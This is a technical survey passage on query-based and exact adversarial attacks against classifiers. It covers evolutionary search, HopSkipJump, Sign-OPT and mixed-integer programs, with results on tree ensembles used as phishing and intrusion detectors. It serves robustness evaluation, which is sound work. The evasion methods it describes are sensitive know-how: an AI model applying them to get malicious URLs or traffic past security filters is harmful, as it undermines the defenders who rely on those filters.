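Evolutionary attacks keep a group of candidate changes instead of one. In differential evolution, the differences between candidates determine where to search next. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used it to look for a single pixel that would change the answer:

1. Create a population of random candidates. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, the attack used 400, each with five numbers for the pixel's position and colour.
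2. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c, and make a child a + F · (b − c), where F is often 0.5.
3. Apply the child's change to the image and query the classifier. The child replaces its parent if it gives the correct class a lower probability.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

If the red values of a, b and c are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the child's is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. The jump's length depends on how spread out the candidates are, so a scattered population keeps making jumps long enough to cross thresholds. Many versions also accept a child whose score only equals its parent's, which lets candidates move across flat regions.

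Su and colleagues changed one pixel per image and got networks to assign 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet images to at least one chosen wrong class. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) extends the attack to five pixels and argues that it also suits non-differentiable networks, but tests it only on ordinary image networks. These results do not substitute for an L∞ test. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) warns that a network vulnerable to the usual small changes spread across an image may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa.

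CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns which features to change together. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) is a tutorial on the method, which works like this as an attack:

1. Draw a population of changes from a bell-shaped distribution around the current best guess.
2. Query the classifier with each and rank them by how close they come to causing an error.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the average of the better candidates.
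4. Stretch the distribution along the directions that worked, adjust its overall width, and repeat.

The covariance matrix, which stores the shape of the distribution, has d² entries for d features, so attackers usually limit the number of features in the search. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) evolved patterns of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours and enlarged them to 224 by 224. The matrix for these 3,072 features still has 9.4 million entries.

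They compared CMA-ES with two simpler methods, allowing 10,000 queries per image. The (1+1)-ES keeps one candidate, adds random noise and accepts improvements. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use random samples to estimate which way to move. These are the success rates against ResNet-50, an ImageNet network:

| L∞ limit | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
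| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |

The second row is weak evidence of how well the search works. CMA-ES needed a median of 21 queries at that limit, fewer than the 25 candidates in its first generation, so random noise alone was enough for at least half the images. The search mattered much more at a limit of 0.01.

Qiu and colleagues remark that evolution strategies can be regarded as gradient methods because they approximate a gradient by finite differences. This is clearest for NES, which is a gradient-estimating attack in this report's terms. NES can still work on trees, however, because it can sample far from the current input. How far an attack's queries reach therefore matters more here than whether it estimates a gradient. For example, if x₁ varies randomly around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score of the three-threshold classifier has a slope of about 2.2, which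 an attack could follow. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope is about 0.0001.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates' scores, so the size of a jump in the score doesn't affect it. But if all the candidates have the same score, their ranking is arbitrary and the search distribution drifts at random.

### Evolutionary attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks combine these ideas or change what the search evolves. A forerunner is QuEry Attack, introduced by Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. It keeps 70 images, swaps stretches of pixels between them and alters them with Square Attack's random squares. On Inception-v3 with a perturbation limit of 12/255, it succeeded on 100% of 200 images in a median of 22 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 95.5% in a median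 of 32. At 6/255, the two performed almost equally. Lapid and colleagues say the method could in theory also attack classic machine-learning models, but they did not test this.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolve the input to an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator takes a class and a list of 80 or 100 numbers, and produces a picture of that class. They search for numbers that make a classifier unsure or wrong about the picture. Up to 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the object images counted as successful attacks.

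These percentages are not comparable with the success rates above. The generated images have no originals, so there is no perturbation to limit and no robust accuracy to compute. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count ambiguous predictions, where the two highest probabilities are very close, as attacks. And when a generator produces a poor 4 that looks like a 9, the classifier's label of 9 may be correct.

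Dong and colleagues describe two more recent examples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) use differential evolution to find one-pixel changes in different parts of an image, which shows where a network is vulnerable. EvA, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), evolves a set of edits to a graph, such as a network of linked documents. EvA is closer to what an attack on a rule-based model requires, because its search moves between valid discrete inputs.

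All of these attacks target neural networks, as did Kotyan and Vargas's black-box test, which also uses evolutionary search.

### Forests and XGBoost under three attacks

The most direct evidence on tree ensembles comes from a July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarev. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four security datasets: one of possible phishing URLs, two of network traffic records (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT), and one of encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). They attacked each model with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, the last of which uses only the predicted label.

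Their robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over L∞ limits from 0 to 0.30, so a higher index means a more robust model. Because they rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, the largest limit is 0.3 standard deviations.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
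| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

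On the phishing data, ZOO barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy, while Square Attack cut the index to 0.362. The choice of attack also changed which model looked better. Under ZOO, XGBoost appears more robust than the forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, the forest does better on three of them, although only narrowly on NF-ToN-IoT. (One ZOO figure is uncertain: Rajhans and Khawarev's main results give 0.806 for the forest on UNSW-NB15, but their later discussion gives 0.949.)

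The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was consistent across five repetitions with different random seeds. On every dataset, the average gap was between 0.534 and 0.575, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

Giving ZOO more queries did not close the gap. On the phishing data, the index for XGBoost stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO examined 12% of the features or all of them. In a second test on a smaller sample, it stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. The forest's index fell slightly in both tests. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant score. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because neither test varied the size of the finite-difference step, and in the three-threshold example a wider step can change the estimate from 0 to 6.

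They attribute ZOO's better results on forests to averaging, which makes the score smoother. Tree depth may also have contributed. On the phishing data, the forest's trees were up to 12 levels deep, with up to 4,095 tests each, while XGBoost's were up to 6 levels deep, with up to 63 tests each. With more tests, a short step is more likely to cross a threshold.

ZOO's changes did have some effect on XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarev also tracked SHAP explanations, which divide a prediction among the features, and these shifted even when the label stayed the same. A tree ensemble's explanation can change only if the input crosses a threshold, so ZOO was moving inputs across thresholds, but without useful information about which ones to cross.

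Relying on ZOO alone would also mislead someone testing a defence. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. An evaluator with only the ZOO results would have concluded that the retraining did harm.

The three attacks had unequal query budgets. ZOO used 20 queries for each feature plus 20 more, or 980 per limit on the 48 phishing features, while Square Attack used 150. ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite using more than six times as many queries, which strengthens the evidence that it is the weaker attack. The comparison between Square Attack and HopSkipJump is less certain, because HopSkipJump ran for only eight rounds with 20 samples each and might have improved with more.

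The samples were also small, with 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. An accuracy near 50% on 120 inputs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the difference between 0.805 and 0.793 for the phishing forest is too small to be meaningful. Square Attack's 150 queries is a short run, and a longer one might well produce more errors in all eight models.

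### Fractional changes to yes/no features

Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as binary or ternary, taking two or three values each. A binary feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a limit of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of at most 0.15. An attack can turn a 0 into 0.15, a value that no real web address can have. Changing the feature from 0 to 1 would require a move of at least two standard deviations, nearly seven times the limit. Features with the values −1, 0 and 1 have the same problem, since their standard deviation is at most 1 and the limit allows a change of at most 0.3.

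If every feature were of this kind, no valid change would fit within the limit, and all the errors the attacks found on the phishing data would be on impossible inputs. But some features seem to have a wider range, because Rajhans and Khawarev also mention address length and features that take many values. For those, a change of 0.3 standard deviations may be possible.

The effect of a fractional value on a tree depends on where training happened to place the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, changing a 0 or a 1 by 0.15 has no effect. If it is just below 1, lowering a 1 to 0.9 sends the input down the other branch, and the attack's results include an error that no attacker could cause.

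Network traffic is further constrained because its features depend on one another. For example, the number of packets in a connection limits the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two separately can produce a record that no real connection would generate. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this and leave it to future work. A phisher controls most features of a phishing page, as they argue, but can still only set a yes/no feature to yes or no.

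Despite this objection, the contrast between ZOO and Square Attack still holds, because both attacks could use impossible values. But a company can't use the figure of 0.362 to estimate how often real phishing links would get past its XGBoost filter, because real attackers have fewer options than Square Attack had and may search for much longer.

Direct search is easy to restrict to valid inputs. SimBA can flip one yes/no feature at a time, Square Attack can flip random groups of them, and an L0 limit can cap the number of flips. The search can also check that each candidate is valid before counting it. Dong and colleagues cite AIMED (2019), which evolves variants of malicious programs and runs them in an isolated environment to confirm that they still work. ZOO has no equivalent for yes/no features because the smallest valid step is a complete flip, so estimating the slope is the same as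 trying the flip.

### When the model returns few scores, or none

SimBA assumes only that the classifier returns continuous confidence scores, but many logic and rule models do not return such scores. In the four-clause Tsetlin machine from earlier, two clauses vote for and two vote against, so the total can take only the five integer values from −2 to 2. A forest of ten voting trees has only 11 possible vote shares, and a decision tree grown until every leaf holds a single class returns only 0 or 1. A rule list has at most one distinct score per rule, and some rule lists return only a label.

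The fewer values a score can take, the more often a useful change leaves it the same. Suppose a model with 20 yes/no features answers "positive" only when three particular features are all 1, and all 20 are now 0. If the model returned how many of those three features were 1, a search could flip each feature in turn, keep the flips that raised the score, and finish within 20 queries. If the model returns only the final answer, the output doesn't change until all three features are flipped, so an attacker allowed three flips would have 1,140 combinations to try. With five required features among 50, the search using the count needs at most 50 queries, while an attacker who sees only the final answer and is allowed five flips has 2,118,760 combinations to try.

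On such a model, SimBA discards every flip that doesn't help by itself, including flips needed for a successful attack. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the score provides too little information to guide the search.

An evaluator who has the whole model can often obtain a more detailed score than the model normally returns. Coutinho and colleagues, for example, guided their attack on WiSARD by the number of groups each class recognised. For a Tsetlin machine, the evaluator can use the vote total, and for a rule, the number of conditions the input fails to meet. Accepting changes that leave the score equal also helps, because the search can then build up several flips before the score improves. If only the label is available, a score-based attack can't tell which changes are helping until it has already succeeded.

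## Black-box attacks that use only the predicted label

A label-only attack avoids that problem by starting from an input that already causes an error, as the Boundary Attack did in Ding and colleagues' tests, and moving it towards the original input. Each query checks whether the new point still causes an error. The attacker can compute the point's distance from the original without any queries.

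A rule list that returns only a class is therefore as open to this kind of attack as a neural network. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, remark that such attacks can in principle target anything that answers enough queries, even a person. However, the attacks can run without finding a small change that alters the label, and this often happens on tree ensembles.

### The Boundary Attack

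Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, a direct search that wanders along the decision boundary:

1. Start from random noise that the classifier puts in a wrong class.
2. Take a random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
3. If the new point is still an error, take a small step towards the original.
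4. Keep the result if it is an error. Otherwise go back and try another direction.

The attack adjusts its step lengths. If the boundary is roughly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should reach points that are still misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps. This works on a smooth boundary, which is closer to flat over shorter distances. But a corner in a tree ensemble's boundary has the same shape at every scale, so the attack may keep shortening its steps there until it stops moving.

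In Brendel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack made slightly smaller changes to images than three gradient attacks did. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) object that Brendel and colleagues did not tune the main setting of one of the three, Carlini and Wagner's attack, for each image. When they tuned it, the changes had an average L2 size of 0.101, compared with 0.150 for the Boundary Attack after 220,000 queries.

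### Searching for the shortest direction

Cheng and colleagues' attack searches for the direction θ that minimizes D(θ), the distance from the original input to the first error in that direction. D usually changes gradually with θ even though the label jumps, so the attack can estimate the slope of D. From (0.45, 0.45) in the three-threshold classifier, for example, D is 0.05 straight to the right, 0.071 at 45° upwards and 0.10 at 60°.

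To measure D, the attack moves outwards in regular steps until the label changes, then narrows down the crossing point by binary search. It estimates the slope of D by comparing D(θ) with D(θ + βu) for 20 random changes u, with β = 0.005, and turns θ in the direction that should reduce D.

D is not always continuous, although Cheng and colleagues observe that it is for the small boosted-tree model they use as an illustration. From the input (0.30, 0.45), the line to the corner at (0.50, 0.30) reaches an error at a distance of 0.25. A line pointing very slightly lower misses that corner and reaches no error until x₁ passes 0.70, at a distance of 0.50. Cheng and colleagues prove convergence for a smooth D and a weaker result for a D that changes at a limited rate, but a jump violates both conditions.

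The attack nevertheless worked on real boosted trees. On an MNIST model with 98.09% accuracy, the average L2 change was 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the average fell from 0.35 after 4,200 queries to 0.17 after 30,000. It was still falling quickly, so a longer run would probably have found smaller changes. Against a neural network on MNIST, the same attack averaged 1.05 after 52,000 queries, and the tuned gradient attack averaged 0.99. This suggests that the boosted trees were less robust than the network under L2, although all of these figures are upper bounds on the smallest change needed.

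Measuring D takes most of the queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces many of these measurements with a single query each, which checks the label at the old distance in the new direction. An error there means D is smaller in the new direction. Sign-OPT does this for 200 random changes at a time, combines the results into one update to the direction, and measures D again only after making that update. On an ImageNet network, the average L2 size of its perturbations was 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for the 2018 attack and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack.

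### HopSkipJump step by step

Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump estimates a direction directly from labels near the boundary. Write φ(x) = 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and φ(x) = −1 if it doesn't. The L2 version works like this:

1. Mix random noise into the original input until the classifier makes an error.
2. Use binary search to approach the boundary. Query the midpoint between the original and the error, keep the half that contains a change of label, and repeat. Finish on the error side, at a point x.
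3. Draw B random directions u of length 1, query each x + δu, and compute (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu)u. Directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively.
4. Move from x in the estimated direction. In round t, the step is the current distance to the original divided by √t. Halve it until the new point is an error.
5. Return to step 2 and search between the new point and the original.

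Chen and colleagues start with B = 100 and increase it in later rounds. They set δ to the distance from the original divided by the number of features. Because x is never exactly on the boundary, one label tends to dominate the sample. They therefore subtract the average φ from each φ before multiplying by u, which makes the estimate less noisy. The L∞ version uses only the signs of the estimate and moves every feature by the same amount.

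The estimate needs no gradient in the score. At (0.50, 0.45), the three-threshold score has no derivative in x₁, and at the corner (0.50, 0.30) it has none in either feature. The table shows four directions with δ = 0.1, where a positive label is an error:

| Direction u | Label near (0.50, 0.45) | φu | Label near (0.50, 0.30) | φu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | positive | (0.8, 0.6) | positive | (0.8, 0.6) |
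| (−0.6, 0.8) | negative | (0.6, −0.8) | negative | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | positive | (0.6, −0.8) | negative | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | negative | (0.8, 0.6) | negative | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Average | | (0.7, −0.1) | | (0.4, 0.3) |

With many more directions, the first average approaches (0.64, 0), which points straight across the boundary. The second approaches (0.32, 0.32), which points diagonally, halfway between the perpendiculars of the two edges that meet at the corner, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

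Suppose a round begins with the original at (0.45, 0.45) and the starting error at (0.90, 0.10). Binary search stops at about (0.70, 0.26), which is 0.32 from the original. The same line enters the positive region again and leaves it at about (0.50, 0.41), only 0.06 from the original. Binary search misses this closer point because it finds only one change of label, and a jagged boundary may produce several along the line.

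The next step makes up for this. With a small δ, the estimate at (0.70, 0.26) is (1, 0), so the attack moves right by 0.32, to about (1.0, 0.26). The search back to the original now stays in the positive region until about (0.50, 0.43). That point is 0.053 from the original, and the minimum distance is 0.05.

At most boundary points of a tree ensemble, as at (0.50, 0.45), only one feature is at a threshold. A small δ therefore gives an estimate along that feature alone, while a larger δ reaches more thresholds and mixes their effects. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that changing δ by several orders of magnitude had little effect on the results for neural networks, but they did not test trees.

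### What the convergence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues conclude that HopSkipJump can attack non-differentiable models, but their convergence theorem covers a much easier case, in which the attacker has the true gradient of the margin S instead of an estimate from labels. The theorem also assumes that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive number everywhere on the boundary. A tree ensemble's margin meets none of these conditions. Under a second theorem, the estimate points in the right direction on average as δ shrinks, but this also requires S to be smooth.

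The theory is still partly useful for trees. HopSkipJump uses only labels, so it behaves identically on any two scores that give the same labels. Near (0.50, 0.45), the function x₁ − 0.50 gives the same labels as the three-threshold score and has the gradient (1, 0), which explains why the estimate works there. No smooth function with a non-zero gradient can give the same labels at the corner, because the boundary of such a function cannot have a corner. Steps in the score therefore affect the attack only through the shape of the boundary. In a tree ensemble, the boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles.

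Even when S is smooth, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may not be the nearest misclassified input.

### How a jagged boundary traps the attack

HopSkipJump gets stuck in this way on the three-threshold classifier when the input is (0.45, 0.10). To the right of the input, the first error is just past (0.70, 0.10), at a distance of 0.25. HopSkipJump's estimate of the direction there is (1, 0), so it steps right, searches back along the same line and returns to the same point. The nearest error is just past the corner (0.50, 0.30), at a distance of 0.21. To reach it along the boundary, the attack would first have to move up to (0.70, 0.30), which is 0.32 from the input.

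Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three trees and two features, each ranging from 0 to 25. The attack starts from a misclassified point in a box that covers 0 to 3 in one feature and 0 to 2 in the other. The closest point to the original in this box is the corner (3, 2). If either feature rises slightly from there, the classifier is correct again, so an attack that examines only the immediate surroundings stops. An attack that accepts only improvements also gets stuck, because the path along the boundary from (3, 2) to a better point passes through (5, 10), which is further from the original.

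Restarting from several different misclassified inputs helps, because some lead to better solutions, but the number of queries rises in proportion. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT had one start each, and on some large boosted-tree models the perturbations they found were several times the exact minimum. An evaluator who stops when the distance stops falling may therefore have found only a local minimum.

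### Why more features cost more queries

In a space with many features, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so each label carries little information about which way to go. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an approximation for this. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and x lies on a flat part of the boundary, the expected similarity between the estimated and true directions after n queries is about

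1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / 0.64n)

where d is the number of features and a similarity of 1 again means identical directions. The formula gives these figures:

| Number of features | Similarity after 100 queries | Queries needed for a similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (the phishing data) | 0.76 | 25 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 0.27 | 410 |
| 150,528 (an ImageNet image) | 0.02 | 79,000 |

Rajhans and Khawarev used 20 samples per round on the phishing data, which gives an expected similarity of 0.46. HopSkipJump can easily handle tables of this size, so traps are likely to be a bigger problem there than the number of features.

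An attack can make progress with a poor estimate, because the next binary search removes much of the error. Chen and colleagues compared the median L2 size of the changes that three attacks found on residual networks, a common type of image classifier:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 20,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 2.71 |
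| Cheng and colleagues' 2018 attack | 2.07 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 0.84 |

An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change to every value has seven times the L2 norm. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes were 17 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but after 20,000 they were only 6.5 times as large, so the extra values had mainly slowed the attack.

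Sign-OPT's convergence bound has a term proportional to d/√Q, where d is the number of features and Q is the number of random changes per round. Running more rounds does not reduce this term. If d doubles, Q has to quadruple to keep the term the same. In the paper's comparison, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump used similar numbers of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended slightly closer to the original input.

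### Classifiers that answer at random

HopSkipJump assumes that the same input always gets the same label. A trained random forest meets this condition, but a program that samples its answer or a defence that randomly crops each image does not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed a small share of an MNIST network's answers and measured the median L2 distance that each attack reached, divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

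| Answers changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers from the classifier harm HopSkipJump's binary search much more than its direction estimate. On an MNIST image, the default settings require about 15 halvings, so if 5% of answers are wrong, more than half of all searches contain at least one wrong answer. An early wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the line. The direction estimate is less affected because it averages over many queries. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, it needs only about 23% more queries at this error rate.

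PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's binary search with a statistical one. It keeps a probability distribution over the position of the boundary, how gradually the classifier's answers change across it, and the noise level. It queries wherever the answer should be most informative, and uses the results to work out how many samples the direction estimate needs. It behaves almost like HopSkipJump on a classifier without noise.

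Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several published defences that add randomness, and found that the randomness gave almost no extra protection. Under heavy noise, though, one attack could take a million queries. An evaluator who can switch off the randomness or fix the random seed can avoid most of those queries.

### A random forest on binarised images

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on one non-standard classifier, a random forest that receives MNIST images after a filter has turned each pixel into 0 or 1. The attack changed the original grey values, and the filter was part of the classifier. They tried two thresholds for the filter:

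| Threshold | Clean accuracy | HopSkipJump with an L2 limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | About 96% success after 1,000 queries |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | About 50% after 3,000 queries, 99% after 25,000 |

The result for the lower threshold is less impressive than it looks, because an L2 limit of 3 lets an attacker switch on every black pixel in the image. Switching on a pixel takes a change of just over 0.1, so the limit allows almost 900 such changes, and the image has only 784 pixels. With the threshold at 0.5, the same limit allows an attacker to switch on only about 35 pixels, so the 99% success rate is good evidence that the attack can work without a smooth boundary. The Boundary Attack did much worse on this second forest, with a median L2 size of 5 even after 25,000 queries.

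A label-only attack that relies on binary search cannot run directly on a Tsetlin machine, because the machine's yes/no inputs have no values between 0 and 1. The evaluator can put a rounding filter in front of the machine, as Chen and colleagues did, and let the attack vary fractional values. But the L2 size of the resulting perturbation then depends on the rounding threshold, so the evaluator should count flipped features instead, although HopSkipJump does not try to minimise that number.

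### Label-only attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) groups current methods much as this section does. It puts HopSkipJump among attacks that estimate the perpendicular to the boundary, and Sign-OPT among those that minimise a distance. It also puts TtBA in the first group, a 2025 attack that uses the boundary's curvature to detect and escape local minima. Using curvature this way may not work on tree ensembles, whose boundaries consist of flat faces that meet at sharp edges.

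Other methods make assumptions about the boundary's shape. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses SurFree, which treats the boundary as a flat plane. On a tree ensemble, this assumption holds exactly within one face of the boundary but fails once the attack crosses an edge. The study also uses RayS, which searches for the nearest boundary by choosing among a finite set of directions, so it does not need to estimate a slope.

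DACES, an evolutionary attack introduced by Duwe, Münz and Hoos in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, makes fewer assumptions. It adapts CMA-ES to work with only predicted labels by ranking candidates by their distance from the original, with a large penalty for any that the classifier gets right. The search starts at the original and widens until the classifier makes an error. While all the candidates are far from the boundary, DACES queries only the closest one, which lets it run for 80% more generations on the same query budget.

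They compared DACES with four other attacks, allowing 30,000 queries per image. Each score below is the size of the perturbation summed over the whole run, in thousands, so lower is better. ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ViT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
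| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 21 | 101 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 6 | 127 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 25 | 52 |
| Triangle Attack | 191 | 162 | 381 | 67 | 157 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 214 | 161 | 380 | 18 | 308 |

Duwe and colleagues found that DACES had the best average over seven ImageNet networks. In their abstract they claim the same for CIFAR-100, but in their results CGBA has the best average there. CGBA, which searches along semicircles, was the best attack on both transformers and the worst on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Since the ranking changes this much between neural networks, there is little reason to expect it to hold for forests or rule lists, which they did not test.

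They also took the smallest change that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image. These changes had an average L2 size of 1.44, compared with 2.26 when DACES was excluded. An evaluator who ran the other four attacks and kept the best result for each image would still have overestimated the average distance to an error by more than half.

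## Attacks that use a model's internal structure without gradients

An evaluator with full access to a classifier can sometimes find the exact distance from an input to the nearest error without using gradients. A tree ensemble's label can change only when a feature crosses a threshold, and a Tsetlin machine's label can change only when a Boolean input flips. A program can search these possible changes and, if it finishes, prove that no error is closer than the one it found.

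### Listing every region

The three-threshold classifier has six regions, each with a constant score, and three of them are positive. For a negative input, r\* is the distance to the nearest positive region.

Each region is a box, so its closest point is easy to find. If a feature's value is already within the box's range, it stays the same. If not, it moves to the nearer end of the range. These are the results for (0.45, 0.10), the input on which HopSkipJump got stuck at a distance of 0.25:

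| Positive region | Change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 < x₁ ≤ 0.70 and x₂ > 0.30 | (0.05, 0.20) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.20 |
| x₁ > 0.70 and x₂ > 0.30 | (0.25, 0.20) | 2 | 0.45 | 0.320 | 0.25 |
| x₁ > 0.70 and x₂ ≤ 0.30 | (0.25, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The nearest error is in the first region under L2 and L∞ and in the third under L0, and the two tie under L1.

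In principle this works for any tree ensemble. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) proves that an ensemble's boxes never overlap, together cover the whole input space, and each have a single prediction. But an ensemble can have too many boxes for this to be practical. An ensemble of 200 one-test trees, with ten different thresholds on each of 20 features, has 11²⁰ boxes, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

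### Ensembles with a fast exact answer

Having that many regions does not always make the problem hard. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, show that for one-test trees and an L∞ limit, the exact answer takes little more work than sorting the thresholds. Each tree depends on one feature, and under L∞ each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do. The evaluator can therefore treat the features separately:

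1. Take all the trees that test a given feature.
2. Look at every constant piece of their combined score within ε of the feature's original value, and keep the most harmful one.
3. Add up these worst cases over all features. If the total still gives the original label, no change within the limit can alter it.

For the three-threshold classifier at (0.45, 0.10) with ε = 0.15, x₁ can reach 0.60 and contribute 0.6, but x₂ can reach only 0.25 and contributes nothing. The highest possible score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the input is robust. With ε = 0.21, x₂ can reach 0.31 and add 0.5, which makes the score positive. For the ensemble of 200 trees, this method checks at most 220 pieces instead of 7 × 10²⁰ regions.

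A single decision tree of any depth is also easy to attack, because each leaf covers one box in the input space and the evaluator can measure the distance from the input to every leaf that predicts another class.

Sums of deeper trees are harder because a leaf can depend on several features at once. Andriushchenko and Hein offer a quick test that adds up the values of the most harmful leaf each tree could reach within the limit. If the total still gives the right class, the input is robust. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because there may be no single input that reaches all those leaves. For example, one leaf might need x₁ above 0.5 and another x₁ below 0.4. By training boosted trees to do well on this test, they reached a robust accuracy of 87.5% on MNIST with a limit of 0.3, and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

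### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that for general tree ensembles, even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all.

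Suppose a 3-SAT problem has 13 conditions. Each becomes a tree that returns 1 if the condition holds and −13 if it fails. If all 13 hold, the total is 13. If one or more fail, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble can therefore produce a positive score only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a method that could quickly find such a score, or rule it out, for every tree ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, since it would mean that P equals NP. But the proof concerns the worst case, and an ensemble trained on real data may be much easier to attack.

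### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack encodes the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program and runs a solver on it. The solver minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The program has a variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes it and 0 if not, and a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches it.

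In the three-threshold classifier, let a, b and c stand for the tests x₁ > 0.50, x₂ > 0.30 and x₁ > 0.70. The trees have one test each, so the leaf variables would only repeat a, b and c, and we can leave them out. For the input (0.45, 0.10) and the L1 norm, the program is:

minimise 0.05a + 0.20b + 0.20c

subject to c ≤ a

and 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.4c − 0.8 ≥ 0

with a, b and c each equal to 0 or 1.

The first line gives the size of the change. x₁ has to rise by 0.05 to pass the first test and by a further 0.20 to pass the third. The second line keeps the tests consistent, since x₁ cannot be above 0.70 without being above 0.50. The third line requires the label to change. Three combinations satisfy the constraints, one for each positive region, and the smallest change is 0.25, as in the table.

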